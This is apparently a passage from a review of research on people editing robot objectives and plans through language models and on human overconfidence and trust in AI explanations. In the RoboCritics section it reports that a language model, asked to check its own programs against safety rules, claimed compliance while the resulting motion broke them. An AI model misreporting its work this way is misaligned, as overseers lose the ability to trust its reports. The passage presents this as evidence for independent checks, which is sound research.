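Schroder and colleagues gave each participant one of three jobs: setting a table, emptying two cups into a bowl, or clearing a table into a box. Everyone did their job with three versions of the screen, in varying order, and had up to ten minutes to plan each time. All three versions let people type requests and run the result in a simulator. One offered only this, another also listed the main steps of the plan, and the third let people open each step, play it by itself and change its details, such as the exact position of a cup.

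People felt more in control with the editable plan than with prompts alone (3.50 vs. 3.15 out of 5) and found the robot easier to understand (4.77 vs. 4.34 out of 7). The plain list of steps didn't differ significantly from either of the other versions on these ratings. The researchers scored success from 0 to 3 by checking whether each object had ended up in the right place. Success and usability ratings didn't differ significantly among the three versions, and usability was below average for all of them.

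People revised their work 6.9 times on average with the editable plan and 3.7 times with prompts alone, but the extra revising brought no measurable gain. They also reported a higher workload with the editable plan than with the plain list, though the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest job. One participant pointed out that the positions in that task were already correct.

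The experiment could have missed a real benefit because success had only four possible scores and people got better with each attempt whichever version they used. Some people also kept rewording their request when they had trouble placing an object, although changing a number would have been quicker and more effective. A person who thinks "next to the bowl" may not realise that this corresponds to a value in a coordinate box. Others welcomed the numbers, and one called typing a value "much easier" than explaining a position in words.

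A more basic limit of a preview is that it can show the right path even when the robot's objective is missing a feature. The FLEX researchers built this problem into their test situations. In one, a phone lies against a laptop. The robot has a feature for laptops but none for phones, and it avoids the phone only because it steers around the laptop. The user sees the right path and has no error to correct. In the next situation the laptop is gone, and nothing in the robot's objective keeps its coffee away from the phone.

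A preview of the current table would have shown the same reassuring path. Previews are still useful because they show mistakes in the path before anything spills, but they should include a few altered scenes. Software could remove one object at a time and show the user any case where the path changes. For the laptop and the phone, this would take only two extra simulations. None of these studies tested such a display.

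### A second model to check the first

Woods and Seifi compared two systems that had the same screen but different software behind it. Their 12 participants had little or no experience of robotics or programming. In a simulated care setting, participants asked a robot to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed someone. The basic system used one language model to write each program. In the fuller system, a second model compared the program with the request before the robot ran it, and the program went back for revision if something seemed wrong. The fuller system also saved recurring sequences of actions as reusable skills.

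Of the 12 people, 11 succeeded at rearranging the objects with the fuller system and six with the basic one. For preparing the meal, 11 succeeded with each. For feeding, eight succeeded with the fuller system and nine with the basic one. Feeding often needed small adjustments at the end, so a quick response was more useful than a careful plan. The fuller system needed about a third to a half as many prompts, which probably explains why nearly everyone preferred it. Woods and Seifi don't report a significance test for success, and with so few people only the difference in rearranging looks substantial.

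Part of that difference came from how people phrased their requests. They tended to ask for the whole result at once, such as swapping a knife and a spoon, and the basic system often failed unless they broke the request into steps, which they did after some practice. Some people using other robots had the opposite problem: they had trouble describing goals because they thought in steps.

In tests with fixed prompts and no participants, the second model raised success on feeding requests with several steps from 2% to 98%. On requests about position, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, it raised success from 24% to 76%, but the complete system with saved skills succeeded only 40% of the time. These figures varied a lot between runs, but a robot that reuses an earlier solution may reuse one that doesn't quite fit.

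The second model checks the program only against what the person typed, so it can catch a missing step but can't detect that the request itself omits something the person cares about. If the coffee robot's owner types "bring me my coffee without going over the laptop", a program that follows route C passes this check.

### Automatic checks for known hazards

RoboCritics checks the robot's motion instead of the program's wording. It simulates the program, records where each part of the arm is at each moment, and runs five checks on that record. The first check measures speed. A part that moves 6 cm in a twentieth of a second is travelling at 1.2 metres per second, above the recommended limit of 1 metre per second, so the user gets a warning. The other four detect collisions between the gripper and nearby objects, gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand, fast movement in the direction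 the gripper's fingers point, and use of too much space. A button beside each warning sends it to the language model, which rewrites the program.

Measuring the motion works better than telling the language model to be careful. When Kim and colleagues put the safety rules in the model's instructions and asked it to review its own work, it often reported that its programs followed the rules even though the resulting motion broke them. These programs averaged 6.3 out of 10 across three tasks, compared with 7.7 when the separate checks sent back warnings.

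In the user study, nine of the 18 participants had the checks. The same five checks were also used to calculate the scores, with two points for no problem, one for a warning and none for an error.

| Task | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling objects | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Sorting apples | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.6 | 3.9 |

The first two differences were significant, but the third, on the hardest task, wasn't. Participants who had the checks didn't find the system significantly easier to use or more demanding. They could see and try to remove the same warnings that would later lower their scores. Scoring people this way is reasonable if the warnings match real hazards, but the researchers hadn't yet compared the warnings with the judgement of robotics experts.

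The score also did not measure whether the robot completed its task, so a program that hardly moved the arm would have scored well. One participant saw a mild version of this problem when a fix left the robot stuck avoiding an object it could have passed over. Another admitted to being "kind of lazy" and clicked the buttons without examining the changes.

| Fault | Can an automatic check catch it? |
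|---|---|
| Part of the arm moves too fast | Yes, from its positions and times |
| The gripper hits an object | Yes, if the object is in the software's model of the scene |
| The arm could trap a hand | Yes, though the software may not be able to fix it |
| The robot does a different task from the one requested | Only by comparing its behaviour with the request |
| The robot follows a request that left out a preference | No |
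| The robot avoids all electronics when its owner meant one laptop | No |

Trapped hands were the hardest hazard to remove. The checks could detect the danger, but the language model had only a small set of commands for fixing it, and slowing the arm doesn't widen the gap that could trap a hand. The collision check relied on objects the researchers had entered by hand and a scene that didn't change, so the coffee robot could pass someone's elbow without a warning if nobody had added the person.

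An automatic fix can also override an owner's preference. SHRIMP's software raises the arm's path whenever it predicts a collision, even if the owner wants the cup kept low so that a spill does less damage.

Robots that obey ordinary users should have such checks anyway. The checks catch hazards that few people would think to look for, and the study found no sign that they made the system harder to use. But passing them means only that the robot has avoided the hazards on the list.

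### Changing only what the user named

A correction should ideally fix one thing and leave the rest alone. The FLEX study compared FLEX with two other methods. One could only add features, and the other started with a long list of features and dropped those that seemed irrelevant. Each participant used all three and rated whether the robot had wrongly changed parts of the task that were already right. FLEX did significantly better than the add-only method (p = 0.047), but not significantly better than the drop-only method (p = 0.074).

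These were opinions about what people could see. A participant who watched the arm avoid a laptop couldn't know whether the correction had also removed a feature that would matter on the next table.

The researchers tested this more thoroughly in simulations with scripted corrections. After each correction, they ran the robot in all five situations, including those it had already handled. FLEX kept scoring well, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features. The researchers later combined the participants' typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again maintained its performance. They didn't count how often a correction damaged a previously correct feature.

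FLEX goes beyond what the user named. In one test, the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the expected response is to avoid all sources of heat and stop paying attention to the fridge, though the user mentioned only the stove. Going beyond the user's words helped in these tests. In the tasks that only required broadening a feature, FLEX scored 0.91, compared with 0.59 for the method that could only add features.

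However, the researchers chose preferences that most people share, and they acknowledge that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or surprising. Suppose an owner had used demonstrations to teach the robot to keep clear of the fridge. The language model that selects which features to drop receives the earlier typed corrections but not the demonstrations, so a typed correction about the stove could erase what the owner had taught about the fridge.

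A safer design would immediately make the change the owner named and ask about the others. For example, it might ask whether the robot should also avoid the kettle or stop avoiding the fridge. This would keep most of the benefit of broadening a feature and show the owner what the software had assumed. However, people repairing smart-home rules sometimes rejected correct suggestions, and too many questions would be tiresome.

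The user may also name the wrong thing. The FLEX test sequence begins with someone mistakenly telling the robot to go near a bowl. The robot obeys, but two situations later this instruction draws the coffee it is carrying towards a laptop, so the user has to withdraw it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that a robot treat a correction as a hypothesis until its observations support or contradict it. This suits factual claims, such as whether the mug is in the cupboard, because the robot can look. But it can't find out by observing the kitchen whether its owner really wants the cup near the bowl.

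Even a correct edit that changes only the named feature can affect the robot's other behaviour. For example, adding a feature for closeness to a person made the coffee robot pass over the laptop again. So software that limits an edit to one feature should still show the owner any familiar situation in which the robot's path has changed.

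## Do people know when their edit is wrong?

After editing the coffee robot's objective, its owner must decide whether to test the robot further or let it carry hot drinks. Few people keep testing an edit they feel sure about, so it matters how reliable that feeling is.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. An owner who gives each edit in a group a 70% chance of working is well calibrated if about 70% of them work, and overconfident if only half do.

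An owner can be well calibrated and still not know which edits to check again. Suppose two owners make ten edits each, and seven of each owner's edits work. One gives every edit a 70% chance of working, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help to find the three failures. The other gives the working edits 90% and the failures 30%, an average of 72%, and so knows which ones to check. Researchers therefore also need to compare people's confidence when they are right with their confidence when they are wrong. The people who checked written rules for robots were barely more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

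Many studies measure confidence on a five-point scale, but an average on that scale can't be read as a probability. The scale starts at 1, so 4 is three-quarters of the way up, not 80%, and the labels don't correspond to any particular rate of success. One person may tick "agree" at a 60% chance of being right and another only at 95%. This is another reason the average of 4.05 among people who programmed a robot with goals is hard to interpret.

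Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, notes the same problem in spreadsheet research. In an experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced people built three spreadsheets each and on average rated themselves "quite confident". All nine made at least one error, and 63% of the spreadsheets were wrong. But "quite confident" was 4 on a 5-point scale, so it may have meant only moderate confidence.

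### How often spreadsheet users expect to be wrong

A spreadsheet is a fair comparison for an editable objective, because its author is usually not a programmer and a wrong formula can still produce a believable number. Panko had 80 business students build a spreadsheet with a two-year income forecast for a company that sold cookers, working either alone or in groups of three, and asked them for the probability that they had made an error. The students had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily.

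| | Average estimated chance of an error | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Working in threes | 13% | 27% |

The groups did far better than the individuals but were only slightly more confident. This fits the hard-easy effect, in which accuracy falls much faster than confidence as a task gets harder. The 27% figure is rough because there were only 15 groups. Panko later showed one class the results and asked the students who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet. Well over half of them raised their hands.

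Such high error rates don't require much carelessness. Panko reports that in experiments at least 1% of formula cells contain an error that the author hasn't corrected. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. Errors in edits to a robot's objective accumulate in the same way. If each of ten edits has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. An owner who correctly estimates the chance that each edit is right could still be too confident in the objective as a whole.

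### Why people are too sure

Rare failures give people little to learn from. If an edit makes the robot spill one cup in 50 and its owner drinks one coffee a day, there is a 67% chance that the first 20 days will pass without a spill. A near miss can even raise confidence. Panko cites a study in which skilled ship's officers repeatedly steered too close to other vessels in a simulator and became more confident in their skills after avoiding a collision.

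Experience doesn't necessarily make people better at judging whether they are right. According to research that Panko cites, blackjack dealers, who have no need to analyse the hands they deal, are no better calibrated at blackjack than lay people. Expert bridge players, who get a result after every hand and study it, are well calibrated. Dealers and bridge players differ in other ways too, but there is also experimental evidence that feedback helps. In one study, people became less overconfident over a long series of questions when the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right.

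People may also look mainly for cases in which their edit works. This could explain why people approved faulty robot rules after finding one plan that won, but the evidence is less direct because Siu and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not observe how people searched.

A third cause is mistaking familiarity for understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named this the illusion of explanatory depth, found that people rated their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it worked. Researchers have since found the same illusion with bicycles and voting. Someone who can name a bicycle's pedals, chain and gears easily assumes they know how these work together. People can easily make the same mistake with a reward function because it is a short list of named parts. The internet radio users who had no lesson on how the service worked also became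 more confident in their understanding without significantly improving it.

### The illusion with an AI's explanations

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI system produce this illusion. Its 147 participants, most of whom reported no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate from an average of 32%. Having three or more dependents, for example, lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also invent a borrower and see the AI's estimate.

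They then wrote an explanation of how the AI worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for new borrowers, and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | By themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
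| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People with a moderator answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the others 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so they had learned something, but much less than most of them thought. Writing an explanation significantly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, while the others spent about seven. Answering the questions didn't significantly lower the ratings in either group. People could get most of the answers wrong and feel as sure as before until they saw the results. Similarly, a robot's owner who imagines the path an edit will produce, but never compares it with a run, can be wrong without feeling any less sure.

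The final drop in ratings may partly be a normal reaction to a poor mark, since people working alone tended to lower their ratings even when they got five of the eight answers right. Chromik and colleagues also didn't retest anyone, so it isn't clear that the lower ratings were more accurate.

Six participants thought aloud as they explored. Most of them looked for borrowers who didn't fit the pattern and used the simulator to find out why. They had trouble deciding how much an exception mattered, and some called the AI illogical when a fact had an effect they hadn't expected. So encouraging robot owners to look for exceptions may not be enough if they can't tell whether an odd path is a one-off or a sign of a wrong weight.

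Technical training doesn't prevent such misplaced confidence. MIT Technology Review reported on a small study in which people trusted visual explanations of machine-learning models even after researchers had altered them to make no sense. In a follow-up survey, about 200 machine-learning professionals showed similar confusion. Many were willing to use the visualisations to decide whether to deploy a model, though they admitted they didn't understand the mathematics behind them.

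### Fuller explanations and different mistakes

An explanation can also make people too ready to accept a system's answer. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, asked seven clinicians to diagnose fictional patients with balance problems, using a program that suggested a diagnosis. The researchers wrote the suggestions and made half of them wrong. Four clinicians saw a full explanation that listed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results. The other three saw only the examination results.

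| | Full explanation | Partial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Rejected a correct diagnosis | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Made the right decision overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

Clinicians with the full explanation relied on the program too much. One accepted a diagnosis, saying "I guess this thing knows more than me". Those with the partial explanation assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history, and they sometimes trusted their own limited knowledge over a correct suggestion. The two groups were right almost equally often, 57% and 58% of the time, so the amount of explanation seems to have changed the kind of mistakes they made without much changing the number.

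The numbers are too small to be conclusive. Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and one person who accepted every suggestion accounts for four of the seven wrong diagnoses accepted in the partial group. Every participant had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether lacking one makes people overconfident. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), which did include a condition without explanations, also concluded that explanations in general can introduce over-reliance.

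A seemingly complete list of features with sensible weights could reassure a robot's owner in the same way. If the coffee robot's objective has no feature for closeness to people, every line on the screen may still look right. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues raise this problem for explanations in general, since it isn't clear that users know what information an explanation lacks.

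### When people can correct the system

Being able to correct a system also affects how much people trust it, raising trust in some experiments and lowering it in others. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used a task similar to EluciDebug's, in which a program sorted messages about hockey and baseball. In the study, 180 people judged a weak program that was 76.5% accurate, and another 180 judged a strong one that was 94.4% accurate. Everyone reviewed 20 messages, and half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Separately, a third of all participants could give the program no feedback, a third could label each message, and a third could name three words that it should use.

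With the weak program, explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, while the chance to give feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Yet people who gave feedback by naming words rated the program as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. They may have trusted it more anyway because they expected their suggestions to improve it. With the strong program, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect alone, but people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

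When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied people's feedback to the weak program, its accuracy rose to 83.6% with the labels and 86.2% with the words. These gains were almost the same whether or not people had seen explanations, so the explanations had made people more wary without improving their corrections.

Many participants also expected the program to correct itself. The researchers asked how it would now sort a message it had got wrong. Of the people who had given feedback to the weak program, 82% expected the right answer, which was reasonable because the researchers had told them the program would use their feedback. But 53% of those who had given no feedback also expected the right answer. A robot owner who believed the same might wait for the robot to improve instead of editing its objective.

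Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a program less, and thought it less accurate, if they had corrected its errors. Their 153 participants checked boxes that the program had supposedly drawn around faces in 90 photographs. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong. Some also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from this after every 30 photographs. The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes in advance. Correcting the boxes had this effect whether the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. The researchers suggest that fixing errors made them easier to remember.

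A later version of the experiment gave weaker results. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the program was learning. Among 107 people, neither had a significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered both. People who corrected boxes did think the program had changed more for the worse than the others did. Two of the four groups were carried over from the 2020 study, so this isn't an independent test.

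The same paper describes two experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 students, using a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Letting people change the program's list of important words did not significantly affect their trust in it or their estimates of its accuracy. Those estimates rose between the first round and the last, even in the group that gave no feedback, although the program's real accuracy stayed at 80%. In the experiment with faces, estimates had fallen over three rounds, although accuracy also stayed at 80%.

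Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arose because the location of a face is a fact, whereas the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. But the experiments also differed in the number of examples and in whether people saw explanations, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, a feeling that a robot has improved over several rounds of editing is poor evidence that it has.

### Trust and judgement

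Higher trust is an improvement if someone had undervalued a good system, but a mistake if the system is faulty. An interface improves judgement only if it widens the gap between how much people rely on the system when it is right and how much they rely on it when it is wrong. A single trust rating at the end of a session can't measure this gap, but the clinicians' decisions could, and they showed no benefit from fuller explanations.

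The best evidence for explanations comes from Smith-Renner and colleagues, who found that explanations clearly lowered trust only in the weak program, which deserved less of it. But they didn't significantly change how accurate people thought either program was. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a series of studies in which popular kinds of explanation didn't improve people's performance on the real tasks that had motivated those explanations. In one study, explanations made people more confident.

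Similar gaps appear when people check robot plans written by a language model. In the SHRIMP study, people felt more in control when they could edit the plan, but their success did not improve significantly. To find out whether the editable plan improved people's judgement, the researchers would have needed to ask them before each run how likely the plan was to succeed, then compare their answers for plans that worked and plans that didn't.

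### What helps people judge better

The easiest remedy is a warning. In a second experiment, before students built their spreadsheets, Panko told some of them what percentage of earlier participants had made errors in the same task. He calls the result modestly successful, and *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) says accuracy improved slightly and overconfidence fell. A robot's editing screen could show how many first edits fail. But a general warning doesn't show the owner which edit to check, and it may lower confidence in good edits as much as in bad ones.

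Displaying the system's confidence had little effect on whether the clinicians accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses shown with confidence above 75%, and 18 of 26 shown with confidence below 30%. The researchers had made these numbers unrelated to whether the diagnosis was correct, so ignoring them did the clinicians no harm, and the experiment doesn't show whether accurate confidence figures would help.

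Asking people to predict the outcome and then showing them the result looks more promising. Online participants in Chromik and colleagues' study lowered their ratings of their own understanding only after this step, and 69% agreed that the whole procedure had helped them assess that understanding. The people who taught a simulated robot arm new features first saw their results on a practice feature, and the better teachers were more certain of success. This fits the idea that feedback improves calibration, though the experiment had no comparison group without the practice.

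For the coffee robot, the software could show a table after each edit, ask the owner which route the robot will take and how sure they are, and then run the simulation. Making this easy to check helps because people tend to accept an AI's answer when checking its explanation is as much work as doing the task, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

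Ten predictions would be too few to measure an owner's calibration. Someone who is 80% sure each time but right only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten. With 50 predictions, the chance of getting at least 40 right falls below 1%. The software should also choose tables on which a small change alters the route, because on easy tables an owner could score well by always giving the same answer. It should ask separately whether the owner wants the robot to take that route, since a person can correctly predict that the coffee will pass someone's elbow without noticing the problem.
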